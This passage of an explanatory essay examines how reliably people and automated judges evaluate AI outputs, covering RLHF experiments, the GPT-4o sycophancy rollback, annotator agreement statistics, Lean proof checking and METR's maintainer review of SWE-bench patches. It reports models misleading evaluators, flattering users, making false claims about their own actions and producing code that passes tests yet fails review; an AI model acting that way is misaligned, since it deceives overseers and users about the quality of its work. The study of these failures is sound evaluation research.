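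They then recruited 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python to judge outputs on 250 questions per task, without telling them whether an output came from before or after the training. The readers had three minutes and access to the story, which averaged about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), far more than most people can read in that time. The programmers had ten minutes and could write and run their own tests. Both groups earned more money for correct judgements.

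| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Stories, ratings of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' correctness barely changed, so the extra approval was mostly undeserved. In one setting, the readers were less accurate than random guessing. The evaluators hadn't become careless, since readers used their full three minutes both before and after the training, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. The trained model's wrong programs were harder to read, and some passed all three to five tests an evaluator wrote.

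The table also shows that evaluators approved between 30% and 47% of wrong outputs even before the training, which reflects their limited time and skill and the difficulty of the tasks. People without a time limit had supplied the correct answers to the questions about the stories, so those questions weren't beyond human ability.

The rise after training is harder to interpret because of how Wen and colleagues ran the training. In the ICLR blog post *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Fluri, Chandna and Carroll found that the training code had cut the stories so short that about 86% to 88% of examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model was not given the story at all, so it could reward plausible arguments but not check whether they were correct. In Fluri and colleagues' rerun of the original setup, the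 trained model picked the same answer letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

Fluri and colleagues then gave both models the full stories, switched to a newer model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, the opposite of the original result. They tested only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the human evaluation. For programming, they found that the code had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions.

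Wen and colleagues replied in a second version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They argue that cutting long inputs is common outside the richest laboratories, and that hiding the story from the reward model simulates review by people who have no time to check a long source.

The reply has some merit, but it only narrows the finding. People did approve more wrong answers after this training, and the rerun doesn't contradict that. But the experiment is poor evidence that ordinary training with human feedback has the same effect, and its percentages shouldn't be applied to current models. It comes closer to showing what happens when training rewards answers that nobody compares with the source. A developer who trained an agent only on ratings of its final responses would be doing the same thing.

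Evidence from newer models is suggestive but less direct. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), training with human feedback raised the share of responses with the top satisfaction rating by 48%, to more than 80%, but increased misleading language such as empty rhetoric and unverified claims. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, Ryan Greenblatt describes agents that try to appear successful and seem to barely try on work that is very hard to check. He is reporting his impressions as an experienced user rather than measurements.

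Smyth and colleagues report that OpenAI's o3 model made false claims about its own actions, which OpenAI attributed to graders that had rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI then trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. The later GPT-5.6 models were still misleading in 93.6% of the file reviews they left incomplete. Smyth and colleagues didn't test whether training on approval caused this. Another possible explanation they suggest is that the training tasks were so easy that models had finished whatever they said they had, so nothing taught them to report unfinished work honestly.

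### User ratings and the GPT-4o rollback

The clearest case outside a laboratory involves ChatGPT's users, who numbered 500 million a week according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began withdrawing it four days later.

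OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that a model update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Its standard evaluations looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Although some of its expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, OpenAI launched it because of the positive user data, and later called this the wrong decision.

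Since the update combined several changes, the episode doesn't show how much the clicks contributed. But users' approval helped to train the model and then helped to decide whether to release it, so a flaw that pleased users could improve its results at both stages. The expert testers' doubts were informal and hard to quantify, but they pointed to a real problem. OpenAI now says it will block a launch over such concerns even when the user data look good. The case is evidence that judgement by people looking for faults is a better check than quick approval by the people an output is meant to please.

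### Critiques written by models

If reviewers lack time or knowledge, another model can point out possible faults. McAleese and colleagues trained one called CriticGPT. Contractors compared several critiques of code with a known bug, and a reward model trained on their preferences was used to train CriticGPT to write critiques they would prefer. On errors that models had made naturally, contractors preferred the model-written critiques to human ones in 63% of cases.

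CriticGPT also invented bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than people did. When contractors started from its critique, they often deleted some comments and occasionally added their own. The resulting critiques were much more comprehensive than those people wrote alone and contained fewer invented problems than those the model wrote alone.

The researchers also ran the critic on answers in ChatGPT's training data that one contractor had rated flawless. When the critic reported a problem, a reviewer who saw its critique substantially lowered the answer's rating 24% of the time. In a separate check, second reviewers who saw no critiques lowered the ratings of only 6% of flawless-rated answers by a similar amount. The comparison somewhat overstates the critic's effect, because the 24% covers only answers it had flagged, which were probably worse to begin with. These tests all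 used single answers, and the code was short. McAleese and colleagues warn that this doesn't represent agents working across many files.

Assistance can also lead people to defer to wrong advice. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues studied this in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), where raters judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. An AI fact-checker was right on 87.7% of the 1,918 sentences, and individual raters on 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where the fact-checker was least confident, it was right 60.5% of the time, while the raters' majority judgment was right 71.3% of the time. Sending only those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

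The researchers then showed raters different parts of the fact-checker's work on these difficult sentences. Raters who saw its reasoning and verdict did very well when it was right but significantly worse than unassisted raters when it was wrong. Those who saw only its search results and quoted evidence improved from 71.3% to 79.3% when the fact-checker was right and were no worse when it was wrong. With this form of help, combined accuracy reached 91.3%.

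In a later round with the same pool of raters, unassisted accuracy had risen to 82.7%. Showing raters evidence no longer made a detectable difference, and showing them the full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate than no help. So human skill can change, and help that suits a novice can make a practiced rater less accurate. The study couldn't count errors that careful people also miss, because its reference labels came from other, more careful people.

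In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), reviewers checked whether cases met the requirements for a default judgment, which a court can issue when the defendant doesn't respond. Reviewers working alone did worse than the AI assistant on every requirement. When they had the assistant's help, they accepted some wrong recommendations but caught most of them, and they gained more from correct advice than they lost from wrong advice.

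Xu, Dahmani and colleagues found much less benefit in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026). They gave a mix of difficult questions to more than 420 people without specialist training. GPT-5-mini was right on 68.9% of the test questions, while the participants' majority answer was right on 49.9%. The best way of combining the two reached 69.3%, a gain too small for the study to distinguish from chance. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of questions, and the model's confidence was little help in identifying those questions.

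On the questions the model was least sure of, showing participants its two most likely answers raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%. Nearly all of the clear improvement came from questions the model had answered correctly. When the model was wrong, participants did 5.3 percentage points better than without help, which could be chance. The suggestions didn't measurably hurt them, but didn't make them reliable at overruling the model. Experts might do better, particularly on questions that require specialist knowledge.

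### Breaking work into claims people can check

Another reply is to split the verdict into parts, as rubrics do. A reviewer who can't judge a forty-page report may still be able to check whether a quotation appears in the cited document. Code can check some claims without a person. Smyth and colleagues' code could determine from the trajectory whether an agent had opened every file, so no annotator had to infer this from the final response.

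Xu and colleagues also tried a version of this. GPT-5-mini split each question into about nine parts on average, answered them, sent the low-confidence ones (about a fifth) to people, and then combined all the answers. Compared with unassisted people, accuracy rose by 25 points on questions about long stories and by 10 on questions that required web searches, but fell by 41.7 points on graduate-level science questions. The test had only 122 questions across eight datasets, so each of these figures is very uncertain.

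Splitting the questions gave no improvement on three of the datasets, which asked whether someone, in some cases an AI, was acting deceptively. This failure is easier to interpret. The model had divided up the topic of the conversation, so a participant might check several pieces of gardening advice without anyone being asked whether the speaker was behaving suspiciously. The problem can lie in how the parts fit together or in what is missing, even when every part is correct.

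*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports a similar problem in 44 agent runs, where an AI verifier approved work that it should have rejected. The original errors were 16 wrong decisions, 16 fabrications, six garbled handoffs, four misread observations and two faulty briefs. Tracing a claim to its source would expose a fabrication, but someone has to compare the work with the user's request to notice a faulty brief.

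A good layout doesn't automatically solve this. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* describes an interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but their final accuracy was not meaningfully better. Saving time is useful, but higher confidence without higher accuracy is a risk, especially if the reviewer's approval is the last check.

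### Letting a proof checker decide

In mathematics, software can replace human approval of correctness almost entirely. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one that has been checked in full against the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Computers usually do the checking because there are too many steps for a person. Lean is a language for writing such proofs, and its checker accepts a proof only if every step follows. A model therefore can't get a faulty proof accepted by making it sound convincing.

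Mathematicians used formal checking before AI could write the proofs. In December 2020, Peter Scholze asked for a formal check of a difficult proof, and a team of mathematicians completed it in July 2022 (Lee, 2026, *(auto)formalization, but why*). AI has since made proofs far faster to produce. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers presenting full or partial solutions to 372 open problems. Its models had spent an average of three hours on each result.

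About 45% of the papers came with Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post for mathematicians. By mid-November, OpenAI had retracted three papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code. A proof checker catches small slips like this, which a tired referee can miss.

Lean checks whether the formal statement follows from the axioms and assumptions in the code. People still have to check that this statement is the one they care about. If someone tried to prove that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but defined "prime" so that every positive whole number counted, Lean would accept a very short proof of a worthless result. A reviewer also has to check that the code contains no extra axioms and no "sorry", a keyword that stands in for a missing proof. Xena adds that Lean itself has had a bug in its checking, and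 that nobody had yet systematically run the necessary tests on OpenAI's release.

This is still much less work than checking the whole proof, since the statement and its definitions are usually far shorter. But the saving applies only to the formal theorem. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) found in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that the Lean version of OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, doesn't follow the written one. So even if the Lean proof is correct, the written argument, which is the version most mathematicians will read, could still be wrong.

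Bastounis and colleagues also prove that translating mathematical prose faithfully into formal language is, in general, harder than any computational problem. Their result is about handling every possible ambiguity in every possible text, so it doesn't rule out a specialist reading one formal statement and confirming that it means what it should.

Even a correct theorem with a faithful statement may not be worth anyone's time. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) argue that a theorem becomes part of mathematics only after people have read, criticised and absorbed it, and that a flood of unreadable proofs uses up the limited attention this requires. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), Benjamin Friedman says he believes results that Lean has checked, but regards this as close to an appeal to authority and doesn't think he knows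 a result until he has studied it himself. These are good reasons for people to keep reading proofs, but not for trusting a human referee over Lean on whether a proof is valid.

Most of what agents produce can't be checked formally, the way Lean checks proofs, because a formal check requires a complete and exact statement of what counts as success. People can write such a statement for theorems and some software, but not for a golf club's manual, so someone still has to read the manual.

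## Do annotators agree with one another?

Two people who read the golf club's manual may well disagree about whether it is easy to follow. Such disagreement complicates every use of human verdicts. If experts' verdicts are the reference standard, the score depends on which experts gave them. If people validate an automated scorer, the team has to decide whose verdicts the scorer should match. Statistical correction has the same problem, because stricter annotators would lower the corrected pass rate.

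### How often annotators agree about agents' work

In *TraceDance*, Min, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built tests from records of coding agents and general assistants at work. They cut each record just before the agent did something undesirable, such as retrying a failed job without reading its error log, and asked other models to produce the next turn. Two annotators from a group of eight scored each response from 0 to 5 against a rubric, and a score of 4 or more counted as a pass.

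On 84 responses, the two annotators gave the same pass-or-fail verdict 81.0% of the time. But they passed just 16.7% of responses, so someone who failed every response without reading it would have agreed with them 83.3% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.31. The published rates imply that both annotators passed six responses, both failed 62, and they split on 16. When one annotator passed a response, the other also passed it only 43% of the time.

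The verdicts in *IHBench* were more evenly balanced, but kappa was not much higher. Annotators recruited through the research platform Prolific judged what a voice agent said after a caller interrupted it. In one study, they chose which of two replies better served the next step of the task. In the other, they answered pass-or-fail questions about a single reply, such as whether the agent resumed its sentence after the caller said "mm-hm". They agreed on 73% of the pass-or-fail verdicts, with a kappa of 0.40, which implies that they passed either about two-thirds of the replies or about one-third. Two-thirds is more likely, because the judge passed between 40% and 70% of each model's replies.

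Both studies looked at one turn of a longer task. In *Trace2Eval* (Shi, Jie and colleagues, 2026), two people with software development experience graded 56 finished pieces of agents' work. They scored each piece from 0 to 2 on 11 aspects of quality, so there is no pass rate.

| Study | What two annotators judged | Pass rate | Agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Min and colleagues | An agent's next turn, pass or fail | 16.7% | 81% | 0.31 |
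| *IHBench* | The better of two replies | None (a choice) | 72% | 0.43 |
| *IHBench* | One reply, pass or fail | About 66%, inferred | 73% | 0.40 |
| Shi and colleagues | Whether the software runs, 0 to 2 | None (graded) | – | 0.62 |
| Shi and colleagues | Whether it does what the user asked, 0 to 2 | None (graded) | – | 0.30 |
| Shi and colleagues | Whether the code is readable, 0 to 2 | None (graded) | – | 0.00 |

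Two annotators grading the same software agreed fairly well about whether it ran but hardly at all about how robust it was (kappa 0.07). The average kappa, weighted by the importance of each aspect, was 0.34. Agreement was below average on whether the software did what the user asked, even though this aspect has the largest weight in the overall score (22.5%).

The kappa of zero for readability may overstate the annotators' disagreement. Kappa is exactly zero whenever one annotator gives every output the same grade, however carefully the other grades, and one of these annotators may have found all the code about equally readable.

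*PersonaCUABench* compares each of its two annotators with an LLM judge, not with each other. The annotators matched the judge 97.2% and 95.9% of the time on whether the agent had engaged with a requirement, but chance-corrected agreement (kappa) was only 0.55 and 0.30. The judge had said "yes" for 95.8% of requirements, so an annotator who always said "yes" would have matched it almost as often. On whether the requirement was met, the annotators matched the judge less often, 86.2% and 88.2% of the time, but kappa was higher, at 0.72 and 0.75. Those kappas imply that roughly half of the requirements were met, so the annotators were less likely to match the judge by chance.

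These figures also limit how often the two annotators could have agreed with each other. When only two verdicts are possible, the annotators disagree only where exactly one of them differs from the judge. They must therefore have agreed on whether the agent had met a requirement in between 74% and 98% of cases. A direct comparison would give the exact figure, but none was published.

### When a judge agrees with people more than they do with each other

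Min and colleagues used a panel of three language models as the judge. The panel agreed with the annotators 81.0% of the time, exactly as often as the annotators agreed with each other. Its kappa with the annotators was 0.40, higher than their 0.31 with each other, and the researchers took this as support for automated grading. The whole difference in kappa arises because the panel passed more responses than the annotators did (about 23% of all responses), which lowered the agreement expected by chance from 72% to 68%.

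The panel passed 61% of the responses that a person had passed, compared with 43% for a second annotator. But the person had failed more than half of the responses the panel passed. With only 84 responses, the annotators' kappa has a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0 to 0.6, so 0.31 and 0.40 are practically indistinguishable.

In *IHBench*, the main judge's kappa with people was 0.51 for choices between replies, compared with 0.43 between two people. On pass-or-fail questions, the kappas were almost equal, at 0.41 and 0.40. *IHBench* attributes these results to the judge being one fixed rater, while each study divided its items among about 30 people. Comparing two people brings in the quirks of both, while comparing a person with the judge brings in only that person's quirks and the judge's own.

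A judge can agree with annotators more often than they agree with each other just because its standard lies between theirs. Suppose two annotators would rank 100 replies in the same order, but one passes the best 50 and the other the best 70. They disagree about 20 replies, so they agree 80% of the time. A judge that passes the best 60 disagrees with each of them about only 10, so it agrees with each 90% of the time. But if the client would accept only the best 50, the strict annotator was right about every reply and the judge wrongly passed 10.

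A judge can also agree with people by making the same mistakes. If most annotators overlook a wrong appointment date in a fluent reply, a judge that overlooks it will match them better than an annotator who notices it. The two judges in *IHBench*, from different companies, had kappas of 0.75 and 0.70 with each other, well above their kappas with people. They may be more consistent than people, or they may share habits that people don't have. Agreement figures can't distinguish between these explanations, but testing the judges on replies with deliberately planted faults could.

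The disagreements in *IHBench* hardly affected the ranking of models. The five models ranked in the same order by human pass rates as by the judge's, and only two closely matched models swapped places when ranked by choices between replies. Five models is a small sample, but the disagreements seem to have averaged out, as they do in GDPval's win rates. Averaging doesn't help someone who has to approve a single reply, because a second person would have given a different verdict about a quarter of the time.

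### Why annotators disagree

The simplest cause of disagreement is a slip, such as misreading a figure, overlooking a file or clicking the wrong button. The annotator usually changes the verdict once a colleague points out the mistake. Software makes fewer such slips, so an automated judge could be more accurate than a tired person on routine checks.

Unclear requirements produce disagreements that extra care won't remove. Annotators in the study by Min and colleagues rated the quality of its rubrics 4.75 out of 5 on average, but they flagged unclear boundaries between neighbouring scores 21 times, far more than any other defect. A response passes at 4 and fails at 3, so an unclear boundary between those two scores leads to opposite verdicts. *PersonaCUABench* has a similar problem with the question of whether the user had raised a requirement. A clear implication counted, and people can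 reasonably differ about what a sentence implies. The two annotators' kappas with the judge on this question were 0.47 and 0.20.

Annotators also know different things. Someone who has maintained payment software may see that a program would charge a customer twice after a lost connection, while an equally careful colleague misses the problem. Such differences may explain part of the low agreement on robustness in Shi and colleagues' study, although the grades alone don't show how much. When one annotator knows something the other doesn't, the team should find out what that person noticed before averaging the two verdicts.

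Finally, two annotators can see the same facts but disagree because they want different things. Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*, tested models on 615 questions from business-school cases. One question was whether a hospital should promote a division chief whose clinical excellence conflicts with its collaborative culture. An LLM judge marked the answers against criteria drawn from instructors' solutions.

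Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 88.4% with partial credit for each criterion met, but it met all the criteria on only 49.6% of questions. Two graders could therefore agree on every criterion and still disagree on whether to pass the other half, roughly, of the answers. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that many instructors might accept a strong partial answer to an open-ended question.

Annotators could disagree in the same way about the next-turn tests. On average across nine models, 57% of failing responses avoided the undesirable behaviour but fell short of the rubric in some other way. An annotator who checked only for that behaviour would have passed them.

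In *PersonaCUABench*, a simulated user hiring a freelancer asked the agent to confirm a fixed price before sending anything. The agent stopped before sending the offer, and the user gave it 5 out of 5. The original task was to send the offer, so the benchmark's checker marked the run as a failure. Two annotators would disagree about this run if one judged it against the user's request and the other against the original task.

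No scorer, human or automated, can match both standards at once, so someone has to choose one before asking how accurately a judge applies it.

### Criteria that change during grading

One person's standard can also change as they grade. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) studied nine practitioners who used a tool for writing evaluation criteria and building automated checks. The practitioners needed criteria to grade outputs, but grading also helped them work out their criteria, an effect the researchers call criteria drift. Some criteria depended on the particular outputs the practitioners had seen, so they could not have written a complete list beforehand.

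An annotator might not notice the black squares in GPT-5's PDFs until the fortieth document, and then fail it for a fault they missed in the first 39. If the team grades an old agent in the morning and a new one in the afternoon, this change in standard will look like a change in quality. Two careful annotators who see the outputs in different orders may also end up with different criteria, and so agree less often.

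*IHBench* avoids drift in its written criteria by fixing them before any model has replied. This keeps the comparison between models fair, but an unexpected kind of failure may not count. A reasonable compromise is to let people revise the criteria on a trial batch, then freeze them and grade everything again, including the trial batch. Mixing the agents' outputs in random order spreads any remaining drift across the agents. The team can also slip in a few outputs an annotator has already graded. If annotators often contradict their own earlier verdicts, low agreement between them is unsurprising.

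### When more than one verdict is defensible

Even when the criteria are stable, a rater can sometimes reasonably defend more than one rating. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) studied such cases in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. Most studies make raters pick one rating anyway, then combine the picks into a single "correct" label. Guerdan and colleagues instead ask for a response set, meaning every rating the rater considers reasonable.

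The difference can change which judge a team selects. Suppose 70 of 100 outputs have one correct verdict and the other 30 could reasonably pass or fail. When forced to choose, people fail 20 of the 30 and pass 10. Judge A gets all 70 clear cases right and passes all 30 borderline ones. Judge B gets 10 of the clear cases wrong but matches people's choices on the borderline ones.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
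|---|---|---|
| Clear cases judged correctly | 70 of 70 | 60 of 70 |
| Borderline cases matching people's forced choice | 10 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Agreement with forced choices | 80% | 90% |
| Verdicts that people consider reasonable | 100% | 90% |

Judge B ranks first in the usual comparison, although it is the only judge that makes real mistakes. In experiments with 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, Guerdan and colleagues found that forced choices could lead to selecting a judge that performed up to 31% worse than the one their method selected.

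Response sets are a good way to compare judges, but they don't determine a pass rate. If 40 of the 70 clear cases deserve to pass, Judge A's pass rate is 70%, while the rate from people forced to choose is 50%. Any figure from 40% to 70% is defensible, so reporting that range would be more honest than choosing one number. A person who has to accept or reject the work still needs a rule for the borderline cases, and that rule should depend on how much harm a wrong acceptance would do.

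### Finer criteria, training and adjudication

Splitting a verdict into smaller questions helps annotators agree when each question has an observable answer, which is why experts agreed so closely on *MKA*'s factual criteria. Naming a narrower topic helps much less. "Readability" is narrower than "quality", but two developers may still look for different things when they judge it. They would probably agree on whether "every function has a comment stating its inputs", though a program could meet that criterion and still be hard to read.

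The business cases show how a rubric can hide a disagreement. Models' scores on subjective and objective questions differed by only 0.8 points. Once an instructor's solution has become a list of criteria, a grader only has to check whether an answer contains them. Another instructor might have recommended the opposite promotion decision and written a different list. To test how rubrics are written as well as how they are applied, Patel and colleagues had three trained annotators write their own rubrics and grade a subset of answers before seeing the automated rubrics or scores.

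Training annotators does not always produce high agreement. Shi and colleagues compared their annotators' scores and reasons, rewrote ambiguous criteria and had the annotators grade again, repeating this until they considered agreement high. The average kappa was still only 0.34. Training can also raise agreement without improving accuracy, if all the annotators learn the same mistake.

Adjudication produces one label per output, but that label may reflect the adjudicator's standard more than the annotators'. In Shi and colleagues' study, a third annotator read the first two annotators' grades and reasons, inspected the software and set the final grade. When grading how many useful extra features the software had, the original annotators had a kappa of 0.29 with each other but an average kappa of 0.12 with the final grades. Their grades were 0.70 points lower than the final grades on a scale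 from 0 to 2. In almost 30% of comparisons, the original and final grades were at opposite ends of the scale. The third annotator may have noticed features that the others missed or may have been more generous about what counted as useful.

Across all 11 aspects, the two original annotators agreed better with the final grades (a kappa of 0.54) than with each other (0.34), partly because the third annotator had seen their grades. The automated judge had a kappa of 0.17 with the final grades, which were set without using its grades. Comparing 0.54 with 0.17 therefore exaggerates the human advantage. A fairer comparison is between the two annotators' agreement with each other (0.34) and the judge's average agreement with them (0.14), which still leaves the judge well behind.

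### What a majority vote can fix

Taking the majority of three verdicts works very well under ideal conditions. If three people are each right 80% of the time and make mistakes independently, the majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896

If three annotators are each right 80% of the time and make mistakes independently, a majority vote raises accuracy to 89.6% and removes nearly half of the errors. But people tend to make mistakes on the same outputs. Suppose a quarter of the outputs contain a well-hidden fault that each annotator judges correctly only 30% of the time. On the rest, each annotator is right 96.7% of the time, so individual accuracy is still 80%. On the difficult quarter, annotators who miss the fault usually outvote those who see it, and the majority is right only 21.6% of the time. Overall, the majority is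 right 80.2% of the time, so paying for two more annotators raises accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points.

| How mistakes are distributed | Two annotators agree | Majority of three is right |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 68% | 89.6% |
| Half of each person's mistakes shared by all three | 82% | 86.9% |
| Mostly on a difficult quarter of outputs | 85% | 80.2% |
| All mistakes shared | 100% | 80.0% |

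Every annotator in the table is right 80% of the time, but agreement ranges from 68% to 100%. Majority voting improves accuracy most where agreement is lowest. A team that sees 85% agreement could therefore be quite wrong to conclude that its majority labels are excellent.

More annotators would make the third case worse. The majority of a very large panel would be right on nearly all the easy outputs and wrong on nearly all the difficult ones, so its accuracy would be about 75%. A specialist who knows where to look for such faults, or a test that exposes them, would help much more than another annotator.

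Majority voting also can't resolve a disagreement about how strict to be. If two of three annotators happen to be lenient, the majority label will be lenient, and a different three might have produced the opposite result.

### One expert or several

Hamel Husain and Shreya Shankar, who teach a course on evaluating AI products, advise most small and medium-sized companies to let one domain expert have the final say. One person can decide quickly, apply a single standard and revise it without negotiating every change. If that person is also responsible for the product, the labels reflect what the company is willing to deliver. If there are several annotators and none has the authority to settle a question, they may spend weeks reaching a compromise that suits no user.

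With only one expert, however, nobody can see the expert's mistakes. The labels also reflect how strict that expert is. In the example of the 100 replies, one expert would report a pass rate of 50% and the other 70%, and the figures wouldn't get closer if either expert labeled ten thousand more replies. An expert's strictness matters less when the same expert compares two versions of an agent, because the same standard applies to both, but it matters a great deal when a company publishes the pass rate or uses it to decide how much work the agent can do unsupervised.

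A team can use several annotators without having each of them label every output. Suppose it can pay for 300 pass-or-fail labels and its annotators resemble those in *IHBench*, with a kappa of 0.40 and a pass rate of about two-thirds. Three labels on each of 100 outputs would estimate the pass rate with a standard error of about 3.7 percentage points. One label on each of 300 outputs would reduce that to about 2.7 points, provided the team assigns annotators to outputs at random, because second and third labels on the same output partly repeat the first.

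A sensible way to estimate a pass rate is to divide the outputs among several people, with one person labeling each output, except for a random subset of perhaps 100 that two people label independently. Comparing their labels shows how much they disagree, and reading the disagreements shows why. One expert can still write the criteria and decide what an unclear one means, but should not quietly overrule a colleague who has found a real fault.

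When each verdict decides whether a piece of work is sent out, the extra labels should go to the outputs people disagree on. If the work is for one client with known preferences, a panel of strangers adds little on matters of taste, and it is better to ask the client. A second qualified reader is still useful because the client may miss a wrong formula.

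## Where automated scores and human verdicts part

Annotators' disagreements largely average out over a benchmark, but an automated scorer's mistakes may not, because they can favour passing or failing and can affect some agents more than others. Several studies have looked for these biases by asking people to judge work that software had already scored. The evidence is most detailed for code, because open-source projects have maintainers who routinely decide whether to accept changes.

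### Code that passes its tests but fails review

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 problems reported in open-source projects. An agent writes a code change to fix each problem, and the benchmark runs the project's existing tests and the tests developers added when they fixed the problem themselves. In March 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a study of whether maintainers would accept the changes that pass. The study covered five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025 and three projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest), which supply 95 of the 500 problems.

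Four active maintainers reviewed 296 of the agents' changes, 265 that passed the tests and 31 that failed them. They worked on GitHub, as they normally would, and either accepted each change or asked for revisions and gave the main reason. METR didn't tell them whether a person or an AI had written each change. They couldn't run the project's automated checks. METR asked them to overlook missing tests because nobody had prompted the agents to write proper ones.

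The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted when the problems first came up. This time they accepted only 68%. The new reviewer may be stricter than the original one, or the project's standards may have moved since, so a single rejection is weak evidence that a change is bad. To allow for this, METR divides the agents' acceptance rate by the human one:

adjusted acceptance = acceptance rate of agents' changes ÷ 0.68

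An agent whose changes maintainers accept 34% of the time therefore gets an adjusted score of 50%. The test-based scores need no adjustment, because the human-written changes pass all the tests. Acceptance was 34.9 points below the test-based score before the adjustment and 24.2 points below it afterwards. Together, these gaps imply that agents passed the tests on about 58% of tasks and that maintainers accepted about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment.

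The formula is the Rogan-Gladen correction for a reviewer who wrongly rejects 32% of good changes but never accepts a bad one. If maintainers also accepted 5% of bad changes, the adjusted rate would drop to about 28% and the gap would widen to nearly 30 points. The 68% baseline comes from only 47 changes, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%. METR's error margins don't include this uncertainty. Across that range, the gap varies from about 16 to 30 points but keeps the same direction. Maintainers may also have recognised some of the human-written changes, which would make the baseline too high and the adjusted gap too wide.

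The gap seems too large to be mostly a matter of taste. Maintainers also estimated, as a percentage, how close each change was to being acceptable. The human-written changes averaged about 90%, so many of the rejected ones were near misses. METR therefore recounted, passing any change rated above 80%. About 85% of the human-written changes passed, but the agents' pass rate was still 23.8 points below their test-based score, without any adjustment.

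METR sorted the rejections by their main reason. Some changes didn't fix the problem or broke other code, so they were false passes even if the only goal is working software. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions, which the tests were never meant to check.

The mix of reasons that changes fell short differed between models, and the test scores did not reflect this. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests on 51 tasks and Claude Opus 4 on 60, but maintainers accepted hardly any more of Opus 4's changes. Work that would previously have failed the tests now passed them but fell short on quality. GPT-5 passed on 61 tasks, one more than Claude Opus 4, but its code quality was substantially worse.

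Each agent had one attempt, whereas a human developer usually revises after getting comments. METR therefore doesn't claim that the agents were incapable of acceptable work, and expects that better instructions could fix many of the quality problems. It also found that acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but calls this weak evidence. When it included only models that were the best available at their release, the difference was 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1.

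False fails were rarer. The 31 changes that had failed the tests covered 27 tasks, and a maintainer accepted a failed change in only one of those tasks. With so few tasks, the true rate could be as high as 19%. But people had screened SWE-bench Verified to remove tests that would reject valid fixes, and false fails are much more common in other coding benchmarks.

### Bigger changes and newer models

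The human-written fixes in METR's sample averaged about 17 lines. METR's earlier *Research Update* (2025) used 18 tasks from two other projects, where the human-written versions averaged more than 500 lines. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests 38% of the time, and none of the 15 changes that METR's staff reviewed was acceptable as it stood.

Only four of those 15 had passed the tests. If reviewers accepted passing changes at the rate found in the larger study, they would reject all four about one time in seven. The reasons for rejection are more informative than the count. All four lacked adequate tests, three had poor documentation, three had formatting problems and one didn't work properly. A large change to a mature project has to meet many such requirements at once, so it can fail in more ways.

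A rejected change can still be useful. METR estimated that the four rejected changes would take 26 minutes each to fix, while the original developers had needed 1.3 hours for the average task. The repair times are rough guesses by people who don't maintain the projects.

The newest model in either study is now more than a year old. Later work has instead turned maintainers' standards into criteria that software can apply. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) had maintainers of 36 projects write 150 tasks and specify what would make them refuse a change. A solution that fails any of these "blockers" scores zero. Each task took its author more than 40 hours.

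In one task, the agent had to create a single function for printing warnings and use it throughout a program. Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line of a long warning and printed the rest the old way. The text on the screen was the same, so an ordinary test of the output would pass. But if someone later sent warnings to a log file, only the first line would go there, a problem the maintainer had made a blocker.

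In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest, with 51.8% on all 150 tasks and 13.4% on the hardest 50. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) raised the standard in October, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5%. These scores are closer to a maintainer's judgement than test results alone, but software still applies the criteria, partly through an LLM judge. Cognition, which also sells a coding agent, bases its claim of 81% fewer false passes than a rival benchmark on its own analysis.

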